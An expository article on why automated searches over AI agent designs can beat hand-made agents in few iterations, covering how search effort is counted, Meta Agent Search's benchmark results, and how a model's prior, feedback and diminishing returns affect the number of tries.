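# Sample efficiency in automated agent design: why a few search iterations can beat hand-designed agents

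## How a search over agent designs works and how its effort is counted

Automated agent design is a field of machine learning in which one AI model writes, tests and revises the programs that let a model carry out tasks. Engineers still do most of this work by hand, building a program, watching where it fails and rewriting it. In an automated search, a model runs this cycle instead. Several research groups have reported that such searches beat hand-made programs after trying only 15 to 60 designs, a small number given how many programs someone could write. The total effort also depends on how much work each try involves.

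A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are examples. By itself, a language model only takes in text and returns text. To open a file, look something up or keep notes from one call to the next, it needs a harness (some papers say "scaffold"), which is the prompts, control flow, tools and memory around the model. The model and harness together make an agent.

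A harness can be tiny. This one asks a model the same question five times and returns the most common answer:

```
answers = [ask_model(question) for i in range(5)]
return most_common(answers)
```

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the five answers can differ. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, voting lowers accuracy to about 32%. The model is the same whether it answers once or five times, so the change in accuracy comes entirely from the harness, which also makes the bill five times as large. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used a version of this agent, with step-by-step reasoning before each answer, as one of the hand-made designs that their search had to beat.

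An engineer could change the voting agent in many ways, such as asking for nine answers, adding a prompt to criticise the first answer, or letting the model run code. Each variant is an agent design and counts as one candidate in a search.

### The parts of a search

Hu and colleagues divide any such search into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

The search space determines which designs a search can find. A search that can only reword the voting agent's prompt will never add a calculator. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessFlow*, search over complete programs because changes to a harness tend to depend on one another. For example, a new step that checks the answer may require the harness to store more information and stop at a different point. Researchers also exclude some designs from the search space. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*,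 bar their search from switching the agent to a stronger model, which would raise the score without improving the harness.

The search algorithm determines what to try next. Hong and colleagues keep a shortlist of up to five top-scoring designs and draw one at random for revision. Scores determine 65% of the weight in that draw. The other 35% favours designs that have been revised less often, so a design revised once gets half as much of this share as one never revised. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands, then writes the revision. In *Meta-Harness*, by Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), the coding agent itself chooses which earlier designs to read and build on.

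The evaluation function gives each design a numerical score, usually the share of tasks solved, though the score could include cost, speed or safety.

The search runs in a loop. The designing model looks at earlier designs and their results and writes a new one. The system runs that design on a set of tasks, scores it, and stores the code and the score, often with the execution traces, which are full records of the agent's prompts, tool calls, outputs and errors. The model then uses this longer record to write the next design. Many systems filter designs before testing them in full. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), for example, describes a lightweight check that catches invalid or obviously broken code. When the budget runs out, the search returns the highest-scoring design.

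Lee and colleagues write the goal of all this as

H* = arg max_H E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task drawn at random from the kind the agent will face, τ is the execution trace produced when a fixed model works on x inside the harness H, and r is the score of that trace. E is the average over tasks and the model's randomness. The search varies only H, and "arg max" picks the harness with the highest average score.

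A search can't compute a design's average performance over every task that might come up exactly, so it estimates that average from a limited set of tasks and a limited number of runs. *AutoSaddler* (2026) defines the objective as expected performance over all tasks of the relevant kind, but its method returns the candidate that scored highest on a development set within a fixed number of task runs. The development-set score can be a poor guide to expected performance.

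### Two models, two sets of tasks

The search loop has two roles. The meta agent proposes designs, and the target model runs inside them and does the tasks. The search leaves the target model unchanged. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, call these roles the Optimizer and the Executor, and only the Executor acts in the task environment. The meta agent is often a much stronger model than the target. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol revise agents that ran on the small GPT-5.4-mini. But *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) uses a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both roles.

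Separating the roles of the meta agent and the target model matters for explaining a gain, because knowledge of how to build agents has to come from the meta agent, while the ability to do the tasks has to come mostly from the target model or the tools and code in its harness.

The tasks are also divided into two sets, a validation set for scoring candidates during the search and a test set that the search doesn't use. The winning design scores well on the validation set partly because it suits those particular tasks and partly by luck, so researchers measure it again on the test set. Hong and colleagues use about 100 validation tasks and about 200 test tasks for each of six benchmarks (standard task collections with a scoring rule), and their coding agent never sees the test tasks. Ursekar and colleagues add a third set, for training, from which the coding agent learns how its designs fail.

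Some experiments use the same tasks for the search and the final test. Lee and colleagues did this with TerminalBench-2, a collection of 89 long command-line tasks. They argue that the collection is so small and expensive to run that splitting it would have weakened the search signal, and they checked the resulting code for signs of memorised tasks. A score obtained this way is good evidence of performance on those 89 tasks but weaker evidence of performance on new ones.

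### Priors and sample efficiency

A meta agent's prior is the probability it gives to each possible design before it has seen any scores. If someone asked it for a new agent a thousand times without showing it any results, it might often propose voting, self-criticism and debate between several copies of the model, and almost never a program that puts the letters of the question in alphabetical order. The prior is part of the reason Hu and colleagues favour ordinary programming languages as the search space. Models already have extensive knowledge of code, and a search in a specially invented notation could draw on less of it.

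Sample efficiency is how good a design a search finds in a given number of evaluations, where an evaluation is one run of a candidate over a set of tasks to obtain a score. A good prior can improve sample efficiency, and so can learning more from each evaluation. A very sample-efficient search can still require a lot of computation if each evaluation covers many tasks or if the meta agent reads and writes a lot between evaluations.

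### What counts as a try

An iteration is one round of proposing and testing, and the amount of work in a round varies between searches. In *GRAFT* (2026), each iteration holds a population of candidates. Lee and colleagues produced 40 candidates in 20 iterations in one experiment and 109 candidates in 40 iterations in another. Hu and colleagues' search proposes one design per iteration, but if the code fails, the meta agent may repair and rerun it up to five times before the iteration ends.

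The number of task runs per iteration can vary widely even within one paper. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) compares several methods under a common cap of 4,000 task runs. One method makes at most 20 revisions and runs each once on 32 tasks, for a total of up to 640 task runs. Another also has at most 20 rounds, but each round can start with three candidates, and each candidate runs twice on the 32 tasks, for a total of up to 3,840. A third method, GEPA, revises prompts in steps of 14 task runs each, so the cap would allow about 285 steps.

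Evaluation counts are comparable across papers only if each paper defines an evaluation the same way. Ursekar and colleagues allow eight evaluation calls per search, and the coding agent chooses which tasks to run in each call. Tsui and colleagues likewise let the meta agent test on any part of the training tasks, whenever it chooses. *EnvOpt* (2026) instead requires its meta agent to run every task in each evaluation. Hong and colleagues describe their method as sample-efficient because it uses 15 candidate evaluations per benchmark, but each evaluation consists of five passes over about 100 tasks, for a total of roughly 7,500 task runs. The main experiment in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* has a total budget of 64 task runs.

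Task runs are a steadier unit, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) keeps their number equal across the methods it compares, while only recording the dollar cost. But task runs also differ in size. The voting agent calls its model five times per task, while a simpler agent may call it only once.

Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for, captures that difference. A token count can also include the meta agent's own work. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts 100 iterations of its method at about 33 million tokens, but this figure covers only the part where agents rewrite code. Evaluation in two of its task areas takes about half a million tokens per iteration, so 100 full evaluations would add about 50 million.

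The last common unit of search effort is money. Tsui and colleagues set budgets of $5, $10 and $25 and do not mention iterations. They report separate amounts for the meta agent, the target model during the search, and the target model in the final test.

An invented example shows how much the count depends on the unit. Method A runs for 20 iterations, and its meta agent writes three candidates in each, for a total of 60. Method A tests each candidate twice on a validation set of 50 tasks. That makes 120 evaluations, if one pass through the set counts as one evaluation, and 6,000 task runs. If each task run uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, all the runs together use 132 million tokens. The meta agent uses another million per iteration, which brings the total to 152 million.

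*EnvOpt* gives the official prices of GPT-5.4-mini as $0.75 per million input tokens, $4.50 per million output tokens, and $0.075 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the provider has kept from an earlier call. With no caching, the task runs cost $144. If GPT-5.4-mini is also the meta agent, and 90% of the tokens it uses in that role are cached input, 9% fresh input and 1% output, its work adds $3.60.

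Method B runs for 40 iterations and finds an equally good design. In each iteration, it writes one candidate and tests it once on the same 50 tasks. Between tests, its meta agent reads long execution traces and uses 5 million tokens per iteration, in the same proportions as before.

| Unit | Method A | Method B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 20 | 40 | A |
| Candidates | 60 | 40 | B |
| Evaluations | 120 | 40 | B |
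| Task runs | 6,000 | 2,000 | B |
| Tokens | 152 million | 244 million | A |
| Dollars | $148 | $84 | B |

Method B is more sample-efficient than Method A because it uses a third as many evaluations, but it takes twice as many iterations and 60% more tokens. It costs less only because most of its tokens are cached input to a cheap model. If the meta agent's price were ten times higher, Method A would cost $180 and Method B $408, and no other row of the table would change.

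*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) pointed out that a neural network that needs few arithmetic operations may still run slowly, and that two efficiency measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, so no single measure is enough. Likewise, the number of iterations is only one measure of an agent search's effort, and a claim of "few iterations" leaves the other measures unknown.

The six rows leave out the engineering that went into a search's starting point. Hong and colleagues give their coding agent a library of ready-made harness parts, such as note stores and checks on tool calls. For TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues began with two strong harnesses that people had already built and published. A search that starts this way may need far fewer tries than one that starts from an empty file, but its iteration count and cost don't include the earlier engineering.

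## The first result: 25 to 30 iterations against hand-designed agents

The claim that a few dozen tries can beat human designs goes back to 2024, when Hu and colleagues tested a method called Meta Agent Search. GPT-4o wrote the agents, which used the cheaper GPT-3.5. The team ran a separate search of 25 or 30 iterations on each of five benchmarks, and the best agent from each search scored higher than all the hand-designed agents in the comparison. The lead was large in reading and maths and small on the other benchmarks.

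### One iteration of Meta Agent Search

The search keeps an archive of agents, each with its code and its score. At the start, the archive holds the hand-made agents that the search has to beat. Hu and colleagues also supplied a framework of fewer than 100 lines that sends prompts to the model and passes information between steps. The meta agent therefore has to write only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. An iteration then goes as follows:

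1. GPT-4o receives a description of the benchmark, the framework and the whole archive. The prompt describes it as deeply familiar with published work on agents and asks for a high-scoring agent that is also "interestingly new".
2. It explains an idea in words, gives the agent a name and writes the code.
3. In a first self-review, it compares the draft with the archive, looks for bugs and improves details. If the idea is too close to an earlier one, it proposes another.
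4. In a second self-review, it checks the code against a list of common mistakes that Hu and colleagues had collected.
5. The system runs the agent on the validation questions. After a crash, GPT-4o sees the error message and uses one of its five repairs.
6. The agent goes into the archive with its score, even if the score is low.

GPT-4o has no rule for choosing which earlier agent to build on. It receives the code and score of each one but no execution traces, so it can identify an agent that did badly but not the questions that agent got wrong. Hu and colleagues listed detailed logs among the improvements to try next.

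### How the best ARC agent took shape

ARC is a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only grids of at most five by five cells, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing, and ran every agent five times on each puzzle. The agents wrote a short program for the rule, which the framework could test on the example pairs.

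In iteration 3, GPT-4o wrote an agent that drafts several answers with step-by-step reasoning, refines them and combines the best ones. Many later agents kept this structure. Iteration 5 added feedback from several points of view, iteration 11 added "experts" that each judge one quality, such as efficiency or simplicity, and iteration 12 added feedback that imitates a human reviewer. These three ideas didn't score well when they first appeared, but the run's best agent combined them.

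Much of this was already in the archive when the search began. One seed agent is a version of the voting agent, known as self-consistency. Another alternates between criticism and revision, and a third has copies of the model debate in different expert roles. The agent from iteration 3 combines voting with criticism and revision. On ARC, the search mainly combined and elaborated known parts.

The best agent has GPT-3.5 write five programs and drops any that fail on all the example pairs. Each remaining program gets four reviews, one in the style of a human and three from experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. GPT-3.5 then revises each program three times. The agent ranks the results by how many example pairs they reproduce, and GPT-3.5 writes a final program based on the top three. If all five original programs survive, the agent makes 41 model calls per puzzle (5 drafts, 20 reviews,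 15 revisions and 1 final program). The voting agent draws only five answers, and the agent that criticises and revises its answer makes at most 11 calls. The search scored agents on accuracy alone, so it did not penalise extra calls.

A step in the published code probably spoils part of this design. To remove redundancy, the agent pools all the feedback on a program, splits it into single words, deletes the repeats and joins the rest in arbitrary order. "Check the edges, then check the corners" could reach GPT-3.5 as "corners then Check edges, the check". Very little of a reviewer's reasoning can survive this step. Drafting five programs and testing them on the examples may therefore explain more of the gain than the complex feedback mechanism, which Hu and colleagues credit with refining answers more effectively.

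### Test scores

The other four benchmarks have short-answer questions. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM has school maths problems in several languages, MMLU covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. For the first three, Hu and colleagues used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions and ran each agent once. GPQA is smaller, so they used 32 validation questions and 166 test questions and ran each agent five times. A search took 2,500 task runs on ARC, 4,800 on GPQA and 3,840 on each of the others, excluding repairs and the scoring of the seed agents.

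| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Its test score | Meta Agent Search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | Role assignment | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 13.6 ± 1.2 |
| Maths (MGSM) | Debate | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 14.4 ± 4.9 |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | Self-consistency | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 3.7 ± 4.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | Self-Refine | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 3.0 ± 4.5 |
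| Puzzles (ARC) | Self-consistency | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.7 ± 5.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in reading, where F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The margins are 95% intervals. Each margin in the last column is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the margins of the two scores, assuming the scores are independent.

The leads in reading and maths are far larger than their margins of error, but on MMLU and GPQA the true difference could be zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, and that no harness built only from calls to GPT-3.5 could supply it. They suggest that its errors in reading and maths were more often slips that a good harness can catch.

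The comparison also included OPRO, an earlier method that rewrites only an agent's prompt. OPRO scored 67.6 on MMLU and 32.9 on GPQA, within two points of Meta Agent Search. In maths it scored 30.6, well below the debate agent, so Meta Agent Search's gain in maths probably depended on changing the agent's structure as well as its prompt.

On ARC, the lead barely exceeds its margin, and the way Hu and colleagues chose the winners weakens it further. They ran all the discovered agents on the 60 test puzzles and used the three with the highest scores in their transfer experiments. The 13.7 in the table is the highest of those scores. Choosing a winner by its test score makes that score too high on average. If 25 agents each had an independent 10% chance of getting each of the 300 test answers right, the best of them would still score about 13.5% on average. The real agents weren't all equally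 good, but selection by test score could account for much of the ARC lead.

Hu and colleagues don't say whether they used validation or test scores to pick the winners on the other four benchmarks. This hardly matters in reading and maths, because picking the best of 30 agents by test score would inflate the result by no more than about one point in reading and four in maths, on average.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

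A search could produce an agent that does well only on the benchmark it was optimised for. To check this, Hu and colleagues ran the top three agents from the maths search, unchanged, on seven other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | The three maths agents |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 |
| GSM-Hard (maths) | 18.0 | 27.6 to 31.2 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 78.5 | 80.6 to 82.6 |
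| ASDiv (maths) | 89.2 | 89.8 to 91.8 |
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 70.4 to 71.9 |
| MMLU (multi-task) | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.6 | 28.6 to 29.9 |

The large gains on GSM8K and GSM-Hard are good evidence that the search found something useful for maths in general and didn't just fit its 128 validation questions. The reading scores also beat those of the hand-made agents, though they fall well short of the 79.4 reached by searching on reading directly. Results on MMLU were mixed, and in science all three agents scored below the best hand-made one.

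Hu and colleagues also moved the three ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to other target models.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made agent for each model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

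The 41-call agent was the best of the three on GPT-3.5 but the worst on every other model, and it scored slightly below a hand-made agent on the two Claude models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 being poor at judging and refining answers, so that it needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision. But only one point separated the three agents on GPT-3.5, so their order there may have been due to chance.

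On ARC, the choice of model mattered more than the search. Chain-of-thought, which only tells the model to reason before it answers, scored 6.0 with GPT-3.5 and 25.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 25 iterations of search raised the best GPT-3.5 score from 8.0 to 13.7.

### How strong the hand-made agents were

The hand-designed agents were well-known published techniques: chain-of-thought, self-consistency, Self-Refine, debate, role assignment, a method that first asks for the principles behind a question, and a method that collects deliberately varied answers. Hu and colleagues rewrote all of them in their own framework so that every agent ran under the same conditions. They call these agents "state-of-the-art", meaning that the designs represent important advances, not that they had the highest scores on record.

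The hand-designed agents are general recipes, and Hu and colleagues ran them with simple fixed settings, such as five sampled answers or two rounds of debate. The search used thousands of validation answers to fit an agent to each benchmark. The study did not compare the search with an engineer given 30 tries on the same validation questions, which would have been a closer match. It also did not give the hand-designed agents as many model calls as the discovered ones.

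The result is therefore strong evidence that 30 iterations can beat off-the-shelf recipes on some tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can beat an engineer's best effort. The search also beat the same recipes when it started from an empty archive, but it did less well in later re-tests with other models.

### Older searches needed far more tries

Thirty candidates is a tiny number for automated design. In early neural architecture search, which automates the layout of neural networks, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained thousands of networks in one search. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs to find new mathematical constructions, tried about a million programs.

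Zoph and Le's designing network had no prior information about which layouts work. At first it proposed layouts more or less at random, and it learned only from the accuracy of the networks it had proposed. GPT-4o started with a useful prior, which Hu and colleagues describe in their conference slides as covering agents as well as code.

But a language model's prior doesn't always make a search short. FunSearch also used a language model to write its programs, and its search was long. It had a much harder target, because it was trying to improve on the best results mathematicians had found, while Meta Agent Search had to beat a handful of general hand-designed agents.

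The cost of testing each candidate also matters. FunSearch could score a program by running it, without calling a model. A candidate in Meta Agent Search had to answer at least 100 questions through repeated calls to GPT-3.5, and at the reported $300 to $500 per run, each candidate cost $10 to $20. A million candidates would have cost at least $10 million. Hu and colleagues fixed the number of iterations in advance, so the small number was partly a budget decision. The searches might have found better agents if they had continued.

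### Later searches and their counts

Later searches ran for a similar number of iterations. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to improve workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls, over 20 rounds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code for 80 iterations and tested it on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The table compares these two searches with Meta Agent Search and the searches by Lee and colleagues and Hong and colleagues.

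| Search | Candidates | Test of each candidate | Starting point | Best hand-made score, then the search's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues | 25 or 30 | 100 to 160 task runs | Published recipes | Reading: 65.8, 79.4; science: 31.6, 34.6 |
| AFlow, Zhang and colleagues | Up to 20 | Selected validation questions, five times each | Blank template and seven ready-made operations | Average of six benchmarks: 76.0, 80.3 |
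| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | 80 | 10 tasks, rising to 200 for the strongest | Simple coding agent with two tools | SWE-bench: about level; Polyglot: search ahead |
| Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues | 40 (text classification), 109 (maths), 10 iterations (TerminalBench-2) | 250 problems in maths, 89 tasks on TerminalBench-2 | Hand-made harnesses | Text: 40.9, 48.6; maths: 38.1, 38.8; TerminalBench-2: 81.8, 76.4 |
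| HarnessFlow, Hong and colleagues | 15 | 460 to 525 task runs | Each benchmark's reference agent and a parts library | Average of six benchmarks: 64.8, 69.5 |

These counts are only roughly comparable, because both the number of task runs and the work behind each candidate vary. Hong and colleagues point out that AFlow produces each candidate with a single model call, while their own coding agent can run a harness, study what happened and edit several files before it submits anything. In the TerminalBench-2 search by Lee and colleagues, the coding agent read a median of 82 files per iteration. One iteration by a coding agent can therefore include some of the trial and error that would take several rounds in AFlow.

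The two methods also count failures differently. A candidate that doesn't run uses up one of HarnessFlow's 15 attempts, while Meta Agent Search can make up to 150 repairs over 30 iterations without counting them as iterations.

AFlow also chooses its test questions to make each run more informative. Before its search begins, it runs the blank template five times on the validation questions and keeps a subset on which the scores vary most. This removes many questions that all candidates would get right or all would get wrong, so each remaining task run makes it easier to tell two workflows apart. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves task runs by giving weak agents only 10 tasks and keeping the longer tests for promising ones.

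Some of the scores come from the same tasks that guided the search. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the best agent it found scored 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same two agents on the full benchmark, the starting agent scored about the same, at 14.2%, but the best agent dropped to 30.7%.

The studies differ most in the agents they used for comparison. AFlow, like Meta Agent Search, was compared with general prompting recipes. HarnessFlow beat widely used products such as Claude Code and Codex running on the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine only matched the best open-source SWE-bench agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, and it scored below the best closed-source agents. On TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness that Lee and colleagues found came second to ForgeCode,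 a hand-designed agent whose listed score they couldn't reproduce from its public code.

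## How a good prior reduces the number of tries

Meta Agent Search tried at most 30 designs per benchmark, while FunSearch tried about a million programs. A simple calculation shows how strongly the number of tries depends on the quality of the proposals. Let p be the probability that a new design beats the baseline, a hand-made agent. Assume for now that p is constant, that proposals are independent, and that a test always reveals whether a design is better.

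One proposal fails with probability 1 − p, so N proposals all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The search therefore succeeds within N tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and let E be the average number of tries up to and including the first success. The search always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and the search still needs E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

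| p | Average tries to first success | Chance of success in 30 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 96% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 26% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3% | 2,995 |

Thirty independent tries have about a 96% chance of producing a good agent if one proposal in ten is good, but only about a 3% chance if one in a thousand is. Suppose all five of Hu and colleagues' leads were real, and every search had 30 such tries with the same success rate per try. That rate must then have been at least about 7% for five wins out of five to be more likely than not. This is high for new programs, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why.

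### Measuring a prior in bits

Very small probabilities are easier to compare as powers of two. An event with probability 2^−k, or k bits of improbability, is as unlikely as guessing k coin tosses in a row. Suppose that a blind search, which puts pieces of code together at random, finds a good design with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. A meta agent that knows the usual ways to build agents might find one with probability 2^−3, or one in eight. It would need 2^17, or about 131,000, times fewer tries on average. Within 30 tries, the meta agent would have a 98% chance of finding a good design, while the blind search would have a chance of about 1 in 35,000.

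Each bit of relevant knowledge halves the expected number of tries. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a general version of this rule for problems whose solutions a program can check. By their estimate, ten bits of good advice, which might be only a few words in a prompt, can make a search about 1,024 times faster.

The advantage of a good prior grows quickly when several changes have to be right at once, as is often the case in a harness. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) describes a test on a small function that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after division by two. The experimenters misnamed up to four variables and then, as a fifth bug, changed the divisor from two to three. A single edit had to fix every bug. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs none of 100,000 attempts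 worked. A small language model trained on programmers' past code changes could still fix all five. Random edits have to hit on each correction by chance, while a model that has learned how such functions usually look can make the corrections together.

Knowledge adds less where random edits already work fairly often. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared a language model's edits to existing software with random edits. With two of the paper's prompts, the model produced 292 and 230 edited versions that passed all the software's tests, while two standard kinds of random edit produced 166 and 91. For equal numbers of attempts, 292 against 166 is a gain of less than one bit. An edit only had to leave the program working, which is much easier than improving it.

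Some of the information in a prior may come from people. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used the search system ShinkaEvolve to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. All three runs with the system's usual prompt, which contains expert hints, found the best previously reported packing, compared with one of three runs with a plainer prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, since a split this favorable to the hints would occur one time in five even if they did nothing. Still, a comparison between two search methods is unfair if only one of them gets the hints.

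### Levin's universal search

The link between probability and search time is much older than language models. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search that tries all programs at once and gives more probable ones more computing time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs each program for up to 2^i × q steps, where q is that program's prior probability. Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total.

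A program that solves the task in t steps finishes in the first phase where 2^i × q is at least t. All the phases through that one take fewer than 4t/q steps in total. If t is 1,000, this limit is about 4.2 billion steps when q is 2^−20 and 32,000 when q is 2^−3, again about 131,000 times fewer.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* extends this method to a series of tasks by making code that solved earlier tasks more probable in later searches. Training on published code and papers similarly makes a meta agent more likely to propose familiar parts of agents. Achille and Soatto also prove that the largest speed-up training data can give, measured in bits, equals the information the data share with the solution.

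Levin's method divides running time among candidates and stops when it finds a solution that passes a check. A search over agent designs usually tests each candidate in full, and no check can confirm that a design is the best possible. Levin's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this kind of search, although the number of tries still depends on 1/q.

### A prior has to match the problem

No prior helps on every problem. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely and no method tests the same candidate twice (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

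Suppose that exactly one of three designs, A, B and C, beats the baseline, and a search tests them in that order. If each is equally likely to be the good one, the search takes two tries on average, as would any other order. If A is the good one on 80% of benchmarks, B on 15% and C on 5%, the average drops to 1.25 tries. If A and C swap percentages, the same order takes 2.75 tries on average, compared with two for a random order.

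Real problems are not all equally likely, and *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that the exact conditions for the theorems can't be expected to hold. Wolpert replies that unequal probabilities don't by themselves favour any particular method. Someone who defends a method still has to argue that the problems it handles well are the more likely ones. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows that even if simpler problems are generally more likely, no computable method can do much better than random search.

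A meta agent needs fairly specific knowledge of the tasks. Sorting the letters of a question alphabetically is useless for most tasks, but it is a good first step for solving anagrams, because words made of the same letters become identical. A meta agent may propose this step immediately if it is told that the tasks are anagrams, but the same model may never propose it without a description of the tasks.

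### Diminishing returns

Researchers care about how much a design beats the baseline by, as well as whether it does. Suppose the scores of proposed designs follow a normal distribution. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derive the expected best of N such scores. If one design scores at most x with probability F(x), all N do so with probability F(x)^N. This gives the distribution of the highest score, and a computer can calculate its average.

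The values below for 10, 30 and 1,000 designs agree with those in Bajgar and colleagues, a University of Washington table, and Grossmann's *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (2022). The last column assumes that designs score 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Designs tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
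| 10 | 1.54 | 66.2% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 68.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 73.0% |

The first 30 designs provide nearly two-thirds of the gain that 1,000 would. At Meta Agent Search's $10 to $20 per candidate, the other 970 would cost at least $9,700 and add about 5 points. Stopping after a short search can therefore make sense even when better designs exist.

Better proposals help more than extra tries. If the average design improves by one standard deviation, 10 tries do as well as 100 did before. More varied proposals also help. If the average stays the same but the spread doubles, the best of 10 designs is almost as good as the best of 1,000 was before.

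Two searches of different lengths are hard to compare by their best scores alone. *Show Your Work* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the full budget. Real curves will differ from the table because scores can't go above 100%, some designs crash, and noise can give the highest score to a design that isn't the best.

### When proposals resemble one another

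The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N is too optimistic if p varies from one benchmark to another. Suppose a meta agent has p = 0.2 on half of all benchmarks and p = 0 on the rest. Its average p is 0.1, for which the formula gives a 96% chance of success in 30 tries. The actual chance is only 50%, and a thousand tries would do no better. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula is an upper bound whenever the success rate varies like this. They study repeated answers to the same question, but the mathematics also applies to designs.

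If p is spread more smoothly, extra tries keep helping, but slowly. For example, if p follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has an average of 0.1 and many values near zero, at least one of 30 tries succeeds 77% of the time. Reaching 96% takes about 200 tries.

A meta agent may also repeatedly propose much the same design. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs for steering an agent around a grid 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid change. In 87% of the 150 chains of rewrites in the main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, while standard random mutation averaged about 143. The number depended heavily on the prompt's wording, averaging 140 with a request for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 with a request for "a small mutation".

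These models received no scores, and the programming language was tiny, so the figures may not hold for agent code. But the experiment shows that 30 proposals can contain far fewer than 30 ideas. Meta Agent Search prompts its model for new ideas, which is one safeguard against this.

### When feedback changes p

A search that learns from its results doesn't have a fixed p. If p₁ is the chance of success on the first try, p₂ the chance on the second if the first failed, and so on, the overall chance of success is

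1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If each try has the same chance p = 1% of success, at least one of 30 tries succeeds 26% of the time. If p starts at 1% and grows by a tenth after each failure, it reaches 16% by the last try, and the overall chance rises to 82%. If p shrinks by a tenth each time, perhaps because the meta agent has used up its best ideas or keeps returning to a bad one, the overall chance drops to 9%.

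How p grows depends on what a failed test reveals. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a puzzle in which a learner must find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options for each step. The last column below gives the worst case for five steps with ten options each.

| Feedback after a wrong try | How the difficulty grows | Most tries needed |
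|---|---|---|
| Only that the sequence is wrong | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | S × L | 46 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 6 |
| The whole correct sequence | Constant | 2 |

Knowing only the position of the first mistake cuts the worst-case number of tries by a factor of more than 2,000. The guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove hold only if the feedback isn't misleading on average and the learner can work out which possibilities the feedback rules out. A meta agent may not be able to work this out.

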